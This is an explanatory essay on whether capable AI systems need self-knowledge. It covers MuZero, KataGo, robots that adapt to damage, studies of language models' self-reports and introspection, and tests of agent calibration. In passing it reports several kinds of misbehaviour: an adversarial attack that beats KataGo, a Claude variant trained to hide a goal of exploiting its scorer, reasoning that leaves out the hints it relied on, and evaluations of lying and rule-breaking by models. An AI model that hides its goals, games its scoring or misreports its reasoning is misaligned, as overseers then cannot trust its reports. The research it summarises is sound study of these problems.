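- *h* turns what MuZero has observed so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state s⁰.
- *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
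- *f* takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does.

To evaluate "left, then up" in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero computes s⁰ from the screen, uses *g* to get from s⁰ to s¹ for "left" and from s¹ to s² for "up", and then uses *f* to estimate how well the game will go from there. It compares many such sequences before it moves.

MuZero's hidden state doesn't have to resemble the screen. Training only requires it to predict rewards, results and good moves, so MuZero doesn't need to track anything that doesn't affect them. The number of lives left would affect them, but that is a fact about the character on the screen, not about MuZero.

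MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games.

MuZero, which Carlsmith counts as an agentic planner, shows that a system can learn a model of what its actions lead to, and plan with it very well, without any strategic awareness. But MuZero observed only games and could only make moves in them, so it had no opportunity to acquire such awareness. We can't infer from its success whether a planner that reads company emails would develop strategic awareness.

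The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. Only the learning method is general, though. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy can't play Go.

### Poker, plasma and racing drones

Poker requires a player to know something about itself. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. Before acting, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, because its opponents can learn about its hand from its bets.

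Suppose a poker player bets 100 chips into a pot of 100, and the opponent has a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling wins 200 if the bet is a bluff and loses 100 if it isn't. If the player bluffs with probability *q*, the opponent gains nothing by calling when 200q = 100(1 − q), so *q* should be one third. A player who never bluffs lets the opponent safely fold to every bet. To keep the right balance, the player has to know its own strategy, including what it would have done with cards it doesn't have, but it doesn't need to know whether it is a person or a program.

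Control systems depend on facts about a physical machine, but engineers can build those facts into the training. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a device that confines extremely hot gas, called plasma, for nuclear fusion research. The network replaced a set of separately designed controllers and held the plasma in several different shapes. It had learned in a simulator that included the delays and limits of the real equipment.

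A year later Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won most of its races against three champion human pilots. Its designers had recorded how the real drone's flight differed from their simulation and corrected the simulation before training Swift further. A drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a tournament in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

Swift therefore learned to fly a particular drone without having to investigate it for itself. But its designers had not trained it to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot who hits a gate can often keep flying if the drone still works.

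### Why ignorance costs so little in a game

Practice can replace a lot of self-knowledge. A program that often loses after reckless attacks will learn to attack less, even if it has no record of being bad at attacking. This requires many attempts and a clear score. AlphaZero had both, with 5,000 specialised processors generating its practice games. A diplomat can't negotiate the same treaty a million times, and may never learn whether a different offer would have done better.

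The rules also have to stay the same, or what the player learned in practice no longer applies. Nothing in the game can damage or modify the player, and under that condition AIXI could do without a self-model. People outside the game keep the computer running, decide when it plays and set its thinking time. Language models have some of the same advantages when they prove theorems.

Much of the work that worries Carlsmith has few of these features. Game programs show that planning can be superhuman without much self-knowledge, but their designers have removed most situations in which self-knowledge would help.

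### Driving without the big picture

Self-driving cars operate in a less controlled environment than game-playing systems. In 2021, Carlsmith's impression was that these cars combined a route planner with short-term predictions of what others on the road would do, though he had not looked into it. He doubted that this amounted to strategic awareness.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. That strengthens his point that people overestimated how much understanding driving requires. A car can stop for a cyclist without any information about who owns the car or what would happen if it had more computing power.

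However, these cars benefit from information about their own limits. A Waymo car can request help from a person at a remote centre when it can't resolve a situation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and some cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its staff fell behind because so many cars requested confirmation at once. A request is useful only if someone answers it, so the right threshold for sending one depends on how many other cars are requesting help.

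Developers are also building driving systems on general models. Waymo's experimental EMMA, from 2024, uses Google's Gemini, which learned from a wide range of text and images. Driving may not need most of what Gemini learned, but as with Carlsmith's flammable tables, a car could end up with that knowledge because a general model was a convenient place to start.

### A weakness that KataGo could not see

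A superhuman program may have serious weaknesses that its training never exposed. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacking program could feed positions to KataGo's network and read its outputs. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

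One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it nine stones, a head start that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trick to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. The second defence put a program through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program learned to resist. The third used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

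The table gives win rates for attacks of the ring type. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move.

| Defending program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with extra training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with extra training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
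| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differed, so the rows are not a strict ranking of the defences. More search helped. The attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games won only 27% when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. Attacks on the defended versions also took more resources, but none of the defences removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

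KataGo's basic mistake, misjudging whether a ring of stones is safe, is about Go. But the mistake is so damaging partly because KataGo has no information about where its judgment is unreliable. A player who knew that she misread rings could avoid making them, even without learning to read them properly. That knowledge would hardly help against ordinary opponents, who seldom build such positions. KataGo came out in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

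KataGo also stays the same from one game to the next, so an attacker can keep repeating a trick. A human who lost three games this way would start watching for rings.

### Playing from behind

A match in July 2026 suggests that a program may also do worse if it ignores its strength relative to its opponent's. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth roughly 18 points. He had said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

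In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin told reporters he thought KataGo was "too perfect" and took no desperate risks when it was behind. A stronger player who starts with a handicap has good reason to take such risks. Suppose a sound move wins 2% of the time against an equally strong opponent and 5% against a human. A trap never works against the equal opponent, but it beats the human 20% of the time. A program that plans as if it were playing a copy of itself will choose the sound move and beat the human 5% of the time instead of 20%.

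Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* makes a similar point about the second game. KataGo opened with a long, intricate sequence in which a single mistake could have been very damaging, but Shin, who is famous for playing like an AI, played more than 50 moves of it without error.

Three games are too few to show that bolder play would have won the match. KataGo also has a setting that makes it play as if its opponent were weaker, so its operators can supply the information it lacks.

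### Robots that learn their own bodies

If a robot's body changes, what its designers told it about that body may be wrong. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to find out how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, measured how its body tilted and generated several models of itself that could explain the result. It then chose a movement for which these models made different predictions, which helped rule some out. After repeating this several times, it used the best model to work out a way of walking.

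The researchers then removed part of one leg. The robot's predictions no longer matched what its sensors measured, so it revised the model and found a new gait that suited its damaged body. A robot that kept using the old model would have continued to plan steps as if the leg were intact.

Lipson's group has since made such models easier to learn. In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson described robots that learn the shape and movement of their bodies from ordinary video of themselves, and can use the learned model to notice damage and adjust.

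But a robot can recover from damage without working out what has broken. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot thousands of ways to walk, each with a speed predicted in simulation. When the robot was damaged, it tried a promising gait, measured the speed and adjusted its predictions for similar gaits. It usually found a gait that worked within about two minutes.

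The two robots had different bodies and injuries, so their results don't show which method is better. Both needed up-to-date information about themselves. Bongard's robot updated a model of its structure, while Cully's updated only its estimates of how well it could walk in various ways. Similarly, a limping person can learn to avoid stairs without knowing which ligament she has torn, though a diagnosis would help her judge whether it is safe to ski.

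## Do language models that perform well describe themselves accurately?

The robots that found new ways to walk with damaged legs couldn't report what they had learned about themselves. Language models can answer questions about how they work and what they would do, so researchers can check their answers. Even very capable models usually describe themselves inaccurately. These inaccuracies are only limited evidence of what the models know about themselves, because a model can act on information about itself that never appears in its answers.

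### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces what happened inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model when it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model used two routes at once, one to estimate the sum roughly and the other to work out the last digit exactly. A sum in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise seemed to explain their choices by citing plausible causes.

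The model apparently lacked the kind of self-knowledge a cashier has when she can say whether she carried a ten. But it got the sum right, and a correct description of its method would not have helped. The researchers also caution that they can see only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

### Asking a model what it would do

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, using nine evaluations that covered demographic bias, academic knowledge, giving in to a user who objects, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, misusing tools, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent. They tested twelve models, counting three frontier models twice because each was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

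Each evaluation has many conditions. In the evaluation about objections, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user disagreed. They then asked the model to predict these rates and scored it by the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Suppose a model abandons correct answers 10% of the time in algebra, 30% in law and 50% in philosophy. If it predicts 0%, 20% and 40%, it gets a perfect correlation of 1 because the differences between subjects are right, even though every prediction is 10 points too low. If it predicts 0% for every subject, it scores zero.

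A model could score well from general knowledge of how AI models tend to behave, so a good score would not prove self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also gave a model's record to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour. The table gives the average correlations with the model's measured behaviour.

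| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Outside analyst | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.10 |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 | – |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |

Models predicted better with more information, but hardly any better when the question was about themselves. When a model was asked about the exact items, its answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which requires no questions, correlated at 0.53 with the model's behaviour. The people who chose between homes in Morris and colleagues' experiment did much better by this standard, since they were more accurate about themselves than outsiders were.

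On academic knowledge, the models may have had little to know about themselves that wasn't true of all of them, since models find the same subjects hard and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a model. But similarity between models doesn't explain the weak self-reports in the two evaluations of agents that had to follow a company's policies. The model-specific share there reached about 97%, yet plain self-reports correlated with behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08.

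The exact items gave models a little predictive power beyond what the average behaviour of other models provided. This could be due to some self-knowledge, or the models may have used information in the items that the average doesn't reflect.

Wording explains part of the poor result in the first row. When a question asked what "you" would do, models tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", and predicted a rate of exactly zero. When it asked about AI agents in general, they were more likely to estimate a frequency. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions so that the word "you" never appeared before the final question. In this preliminary test, the two versions of the question scored almost the same, 0.07 and 0.06, so models seem to predict their own behavior about as poorly as that of AI agents in general.

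The models were also biased in their own favour. Given only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A hospital that asked a model how often it would hide a mistake should therefore expect an underestimate. Asking the model about AI agents in general would be as informative and less biased.

Another study got a similar result with a different method. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a personality questionnaire with people's ratings of how the models behaved. The average correlation was 0.09, and the margin of error included zero. Raters agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, but their ratings correlated at −0.14 with the models' own answers about caution. Models that described themselves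 as wordy did not reliably write more words.

### Does written reasoning reveal the real causes?

Even when models write out their reasoning before they answer, rather than being asked about it afterwards, they can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for the choice and did not mention the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints into questions for newer models trained to reason at length, and found that the models often used a hint without acknowledging it.

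*Lie to Me* (2026) notes that such studies had each tested at most four models, and that the link between written reasoning and answers varies a lot between tasks. Anthropic found that a single model, Claude, described its reasoning accurately in some cases and inaccurately in others. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had worked out the square root of 64, and its internal activity showed that it had. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one in its internal activity. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

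Written reasoning can improve an answer even when it leaves out one of the answer's causes. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in the next step, as a person can with a figure noted on paper. The written steps may help the model reach its answer even if a hint determined which steps it wrote.

Failing to mention the hint doesn't reduce accuracy if the hint is right. If the hint is wrong, a model that detected its influence could discount the hint and work out the problem from scratch. The omission is a bigger problem for the reader than for the model's accuracy, because the reader can't tell which conclusions to check.

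### Models that describe themselves correctly

Other experiments have found much more accurate self-reports, mostly after special training. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict details of their own responses, such as the second word. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information about that behaviour did.

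This is compatible with the poor results in *Strangers to Themselves*. A model can predict the second word of its reply by starting to work out the reply and reading off the word. But predicting how often it would give in across many law questions would require knowing a pattern that no single computation contains.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report how they weigh the features of a choice. They trained models to make choices on behalf of fictional characters with randomly generated preferences, then asked how much weight the models had given each feature. The models reported the weights fairly accurately, even though common sense would not have been enough to guess them because they were random.

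Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same task to compare what a model does with what it reports. For example, a model might choose washing machines for Gregor Samsa, the Kafka character who wakes up as an insect. Each machine's value to the character is

U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the machine's score on feature *i*, such as noise or price, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest possible scores, and pᵢ is the hidden weight, from −100 to 100. If Samsa's weight for noise is −100 and his weight for price is −50, moving from the quietest machine to the loudest costs him twice as much value as moving from the cheapest to the dearest. During training, the model saw only which machine Samsa preferred, never the weights.

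The model learned to make good choices long before it could accurately report how it made them. Partway through training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

Models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters all ended up choosing about equally well, scoring around 0.9, but only the largest began to report the new weights accurately. Two mid-sized models' reports tended to run opposite to their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why.

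They also built 32 matched pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same choices for the same character. Both models chose well, with correlations of at least 0.9, but one model's reports of its weights scored above 0.9 and the other's scored below 0.3. The experiment shows that two models can perform about equally well when only one can describe how it makes its choices. It can't show how common this is, because the researchers selected pairs with this contrast.

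The researchers looked inside the pairs and found that accurate reporters relied on more of the same components for choosing and reporting than inaccurate ones did. On a scale where 1 means both tasks depended on components in the same way, accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08. The groups overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. In a related experiment, training only early layers of a mid-sized model made its reports much more accurate. A model may therefore hold the information it needs for a choice where the components that produce its reports can't use it.

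In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model has more direct access to its internal states, as described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added a pattern representing a concept to the model's internal activity, without changing the text it received, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection about 20% of the time and almost never reported one when there was none.

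The method matters because a model can describe itself correctly from memory. It may call itself a transformer, the usual kind of neural network for language, only because that description appeared in its training data. In Lindsey's experiment, the model can't learn about the injection from the text, so its answer must depend on its internal state. But when other researchers repeated the experiment on publicly available models, the models often detected something odd but made up which concept had been injected.

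### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues reply that these results don't establish introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires a model's report about itself to meet two conditions. The report must depend on privileged access, so that nobody could work it out from the input alone. It must also come from a second-order process, meaning one that represents something about the model's own states, such as that its answer was a guess.

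The first condition rules out some apparent successes. In an earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the internal activity they caused in a model. After being given some examples, the model predicted which group new sentences belonged to, which looked like introspection. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words did as well or better. When they removed the link between the groups and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always naming the larger group.

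Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition by design, but not necessarily the second, because a model might notice something unusual without representing that anyone has altered its internal states. To check this, the researchers added a "gaslight" test, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but nobody alters its internal activity. A model that detects only tampering with its internal states should not report an injection in this test.

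Two of the publicly available models they tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, roughly reproduced Claude's results in the original version. Both also tended to report an injection in the gaslight condition. When the researchers let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no interference, neither could reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. Llama usually chose an injection, and Qwen usually chose no interference.

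This is good evidence that models can succeed in the original version without monitoring for tampering, but weaker evidence that they have no second-order process at all. A person can know that she feels dizzy without knowing whether the cause is a drug or a spinning room, and Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor might be unable to identify where its states came from. They also could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

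In a related experiment, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states. A model repeated one sentence for 50 turns and after each turn received a score based on its internal activity, such as how strongly that activity indicated positive sentiment. Because the sentence stayed the same, the model could raise its score only by changing how it processed it. Across four models and three sets of sentences, any control was small and inconsistent. In one set, the activity became more positive even when more negative activity earned higher scores or the scores were random.

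However, the second condition is stricter than the question about competence requires. The monkeys that declined hard memory tests benefited whether or not they had thoughts about their own memories. Likewise, a model that reacts to a vague sign that something is wrong could stop and recheck its work without representing what the sign means.

### Can training make the reports reliable?

If poor self-reports come from a lack of practice, developers could train models to report on themselves. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. For one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between its predictions of its tendency to lean towards "yes" whatever the question and the truth rose from −0.17 to about 0.7. But the training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict, so a model could end up partly describing how it used to behave.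 The improvement did not extend broadly to other evaluations.

A trained model can also give accurate reports for the wrong reason. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the activity of single internal components, such as one artificial neuron. The reports were highly accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers overwrote a component's activity with a different value, the reports for many components did not follow the change, so the models must have been inferring the activity from something else that usually accompanies it.

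A model that reports a component's expected value instead of its actual value will be wrong when the component behaves abnormally, which is when an accurate report would be most useful. When Tang and colleagues also overwrote values during training, the models learned to track the component itself much better, and their reports improved on text unlike the training data. The method did not extend to neurons or layers the model had never practised on, so each would need its own training data.

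### Information that the reports leave out

A model can contain information that its reports leave out or contradict. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers normally denied that anything had happened, but its intermediate layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which faded in the last few layers.

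When the researchers then gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9% of the injections instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts they had injected, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. Perfect identification would take about 3.2 bits if the nine concepts were equally likely, so the model's reports were still poor. But its first answers alone would have suggested that it didn't register the injections at all.

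Models can also contain information about whether their answers will be right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success on a question from its internal activity, and compared them with classifiers that used another model's activity on the same question. Across all questions, the two kinds did about equally well, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, classifiers that used the model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better for factual questions, but no better for mathematics.

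That pattern makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers, while the difficulty of a maths problem is visible in the problem. However, a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

Anthropic provides evidence that Claude uses internal information about what it knows. Claude has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default. When a question mentions somebody Claude knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activity that represents a familiar name switches the circuit off. The circuit stays on for an unknown name, such as Michael Batkin, and Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess. The signal therefore affects what Claude does and works as a small, fallible self-model of what Claude knows, whether or not Claude can describe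 it.

A model may also withhold information about itself. Anthropic trained a version of Claude with the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the system that scored it. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity. Blandfort and Pawar tried to rule out such concealment by letting models answer in ways that hid any individual admission, but this did not help. They accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, or tell whether some models behaved well because they recognised a test.

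### Do abler models report better?

If competence required accurate self-description, more capable models should describe themselves better. Blandfort and Pawar, unusually, tested this across models, measuring each model's ability by its accuracy on 1,140 academic questions in 57 subjects. Ability correlated at 0.48 with the accuracy of plain self-reports, but with only twelve entries, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance. The standard calculation gives a plausible range of about −0.1 to 0.8 for the true value, and the range should be wider still because three models are counted twice. When models saw the exact items, the correlation was only 0.04.

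The average scores are more informative than the correlation. Plain self-reports scored 0.04 on average for the smaller models, −0.02 for the frontier models without reasoning and 0.04 for the same models with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are much more capable than the smaller models, yet they were hardly better at saying where they would misbehave. A small improvement could have gone undetected, but the more capable models' self-reports were clearly not accurate.

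Lindsey, by contrast, reported that more capable models are better at detecting injected concepts. But Singh and colleagues point out that if success at his task measures introspection, Llama 3.1 70B is substantially better at introspection than the Claude models he tested. Llama is not more capable than those models, so performance on the task seems to depend on more than general ability.

None of these comparisons shows how much accurate self-knowledge would help a model. A correct answer on an academic exam earns the same credit whether or not the model can predict how it would behave under pressure. A model that knew it gave in too easily to pressure on legal questions could insist on checking a statute before changing its answer, but the evaluations did not allow this.

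## Do AI agents work better when they know their limits and resources?

An AI agent that chooses its own jobs or works within a budget has more to gain from accurate self-knowledge than a model answering exam questions. It wastes less and earns more if it knows what it can do and what resources it has left, provided that mistakes have serious consequences and nobody else catches them in time. Results from such agents are the strongest evidence that competence benefits from self-knowledge. But only one of the main experiments gave agents information about themselves and measured how much it helped. Software or people outside the agent can also often provide part of the same benefit.

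### A dollar for success, a dollar for failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of contracts to write short Python programs. A model could accept or decline each contract. A working program earned $1 and a faulty one cost $1. Half the contracts were within the model's ability, so a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average.

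Let *h* be the share of feasible contracts that an agent accepts, and *f* the share of infeasible ones. Its average profit per contract is

0.5h − 0.5f = 0.5(h − f)

The table compares four agents under these rules and under rules where failure costs nothing.

| Agent | Feasible contracts accepted | Infeasible contracts accepted | Profit if failure costs $1 | Profit if failure is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
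| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Has some insight | 90% | 60% | $0.15 | $0.45 |
| Knows exactly what it can do | 100% | 0% | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Perfect self-knowledge is worth 50 cents per contract when failure costs a dollar, but nothing when failure is free, because an agent can try every contract. In that case, the agent with some self-knowledge does slightly worse than the agent with none, because it turns down a tenth of the contracts it could have completed.

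Between these extremes, the value of self-knowledge depends on how much failure costs. If a failure costs *c* dollars, accepting everything earns 0.5(1 − *c*), so perfect self-knowledge adds 0.5*c* as long as *c* is at most 1. For example, it adds five cents when a failure costs ten cents.

Failure costs little only if somebody can detect it before it does harm. Suppose an agent can do half of the jobs it is offered, each successful job pays a dollar, and each attempt uses four cents of computing time. If tests show whether a program works, an agent that attempts every job and submits only the programs that pass earns an average of 46 cents per job offered, compared with 48 cents for an agent that attempts only the jobs it can do. Without tests, the faulty programs would reach the customer, who might lose far more than a dollar.

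### How the models chose

Barkan and his co-authors first gave models 1,140 programming tasks and asked them to estimate, without attempting each task, their chance of solving it. Every model was overconfident, but most tended to give higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't. More capable models were not generally better at telling these tasks apart, except in the Claude family, where they tended to be better at it and were also less overconfident. Even so, most Claude models were worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

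In the contract experiment, each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and was told after each accepted contract whether its program had worked. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back to accepting about half, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, although it could complete only half of the contracts.

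These models became only slightly better at telling feasible contracts from infeasible ones, so their profits rose mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Declining contracts at random would not have helped, because it lowers *h* and *f* equally. The models must therefore have had some useful information about their abilities that overconfidence had kept them from using.

Suppose an agent's confidence ranges evenly from 60% to 100% on jobs it can do and from 50% to 90% on jobs it can't. If it accepts whenever its confidence is above 50%, it accepts everything and earns nothing. If it then lowers every estimate by 25 points, it accepts 62.5% of the feasible jobs and 37.5% of the infeasible ones, and earns 12.5 cents per contract. It still ranks the jobs in the same order, so the gain comes only from better calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its actual success rate.

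The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. Each model almost always accepted a contract when its confidence was above a certain level and declined otherwise, as a somewhat cautious investor would. The models lost money because their estimates were too high.

This experiment comes close to showing that better self-knowledge causes better performance. The rules guarantee that choosing better contracts pays more, and the models' programming ability didn't change. But the researchers gave the models experience of failure and instructions to be more careful after failing, rather than directly changing what the models knew about themselves. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its stated confidence did, so it may have become more cautious rather than better informed.

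The models also stated their confidence and their decision in the same reply, so the two could match even if the confidence didn't drive the decision. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Fabricated evidence about events that nobody could predict moved agents' stated probabilities by 3 points and their decisions by 48.

The contracts also required little knowledge specific to one model. For most models, Barkan and colleagues drew the feasible contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and the infeasible ones from 193 that every model had failed. A model could therefore do well by knowing what is hard for language models in general, which an outsider could also learn from past results.

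### Confidence during and after a long job

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances better once they have started work. They gave ten models 499 real software problems and asked them to re-estimate their chances of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering judged their chances no better than models that didn't.

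Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found even larger errors on 100 harder software tasks. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated whether it was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Average predicted success after seeing the solution | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
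| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Claude's estimates of its chance of success fell during the work in 97% of tasks, but by about as much when it succeeded as when it failed. Three-quarters of the way through, its average estimate was 17%, which was too low. A manager who cancelled jobs whenever Claude lost confidence would have cancelled some that were going to succeed along with those that were going to fail.

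Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. For GPT, however, this lowered the estimates about equally for correct and faulty solutions, so a simple external statistical correction worked better. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more for faulty solutions. This suggests that looking for bugs gave the agents some new information, but the sample was too small to be sure.

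The two experiments show that an agent can solve a fair number of hard problems while badly misjudging how many it solves. Neither tested whether self-knowledge improves performance, because nothing the agents did depended on their estimates. More capable models released since then may judge themselves more accurately.

### Knowing when the money will run out

Agents also need to judge how many resources a task will use. Their computation is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own record up to a given turn and asked it either to give a range for the resources it would still need or to declare the task impossible.

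Models that completed more tasks estimated their budgets only slightly better, and this correlation of about 0.35 doesn't show that budget awareness helped them succeed. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 75.8% of the search questions, but the ranges it gave as cost estimates contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered slightly fewer questions, 71.1%, but its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time.

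The models were also too optimistic. In all four settings, all five underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On tasks they later failed, they still called success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if each run had ended as soon as the model declared the task impossible. Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs. It would also have ended some runs that went on to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

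Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at $1 each and 40 of them fail. If stopping early halves the cost of the failures but loses three successes, it saves $20, so it is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than about $6.67. The $20 doesn't account for the cost of asking for an estimate at every turn.

This is better evidence of a causal benefit than the correlation, because ending a recorded run early would certainly have saved the tokens used after that point. But the benefit is lower token use, not more completed tasks. The agent also doesn't have to act on its own estimate, since a separate program can read the estimate and end the run.

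### Knowing when to use a tool

An agent that can translate a sentence without help but can't know today's exchange rate should look up only the rate. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment in 18 models on 1,076 tasks. The researchers asked each model which tools a task required, and separately recorded which tools it used when free to choose. A combined score from 0 to 100 was high only if the model both identified the right tools and used them.

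Li and colleagues report that this self-awareness score is strongly correlated with success. The correlation holds for tasks that can't be done without tools, but it is little evidence about self-knowledge, because all 18 models were at least 96% accurate at identifying the tools these tasks required. The models differed mainly in whether they then used the tools, and a model that doesn't use an essential tool will fail the task.

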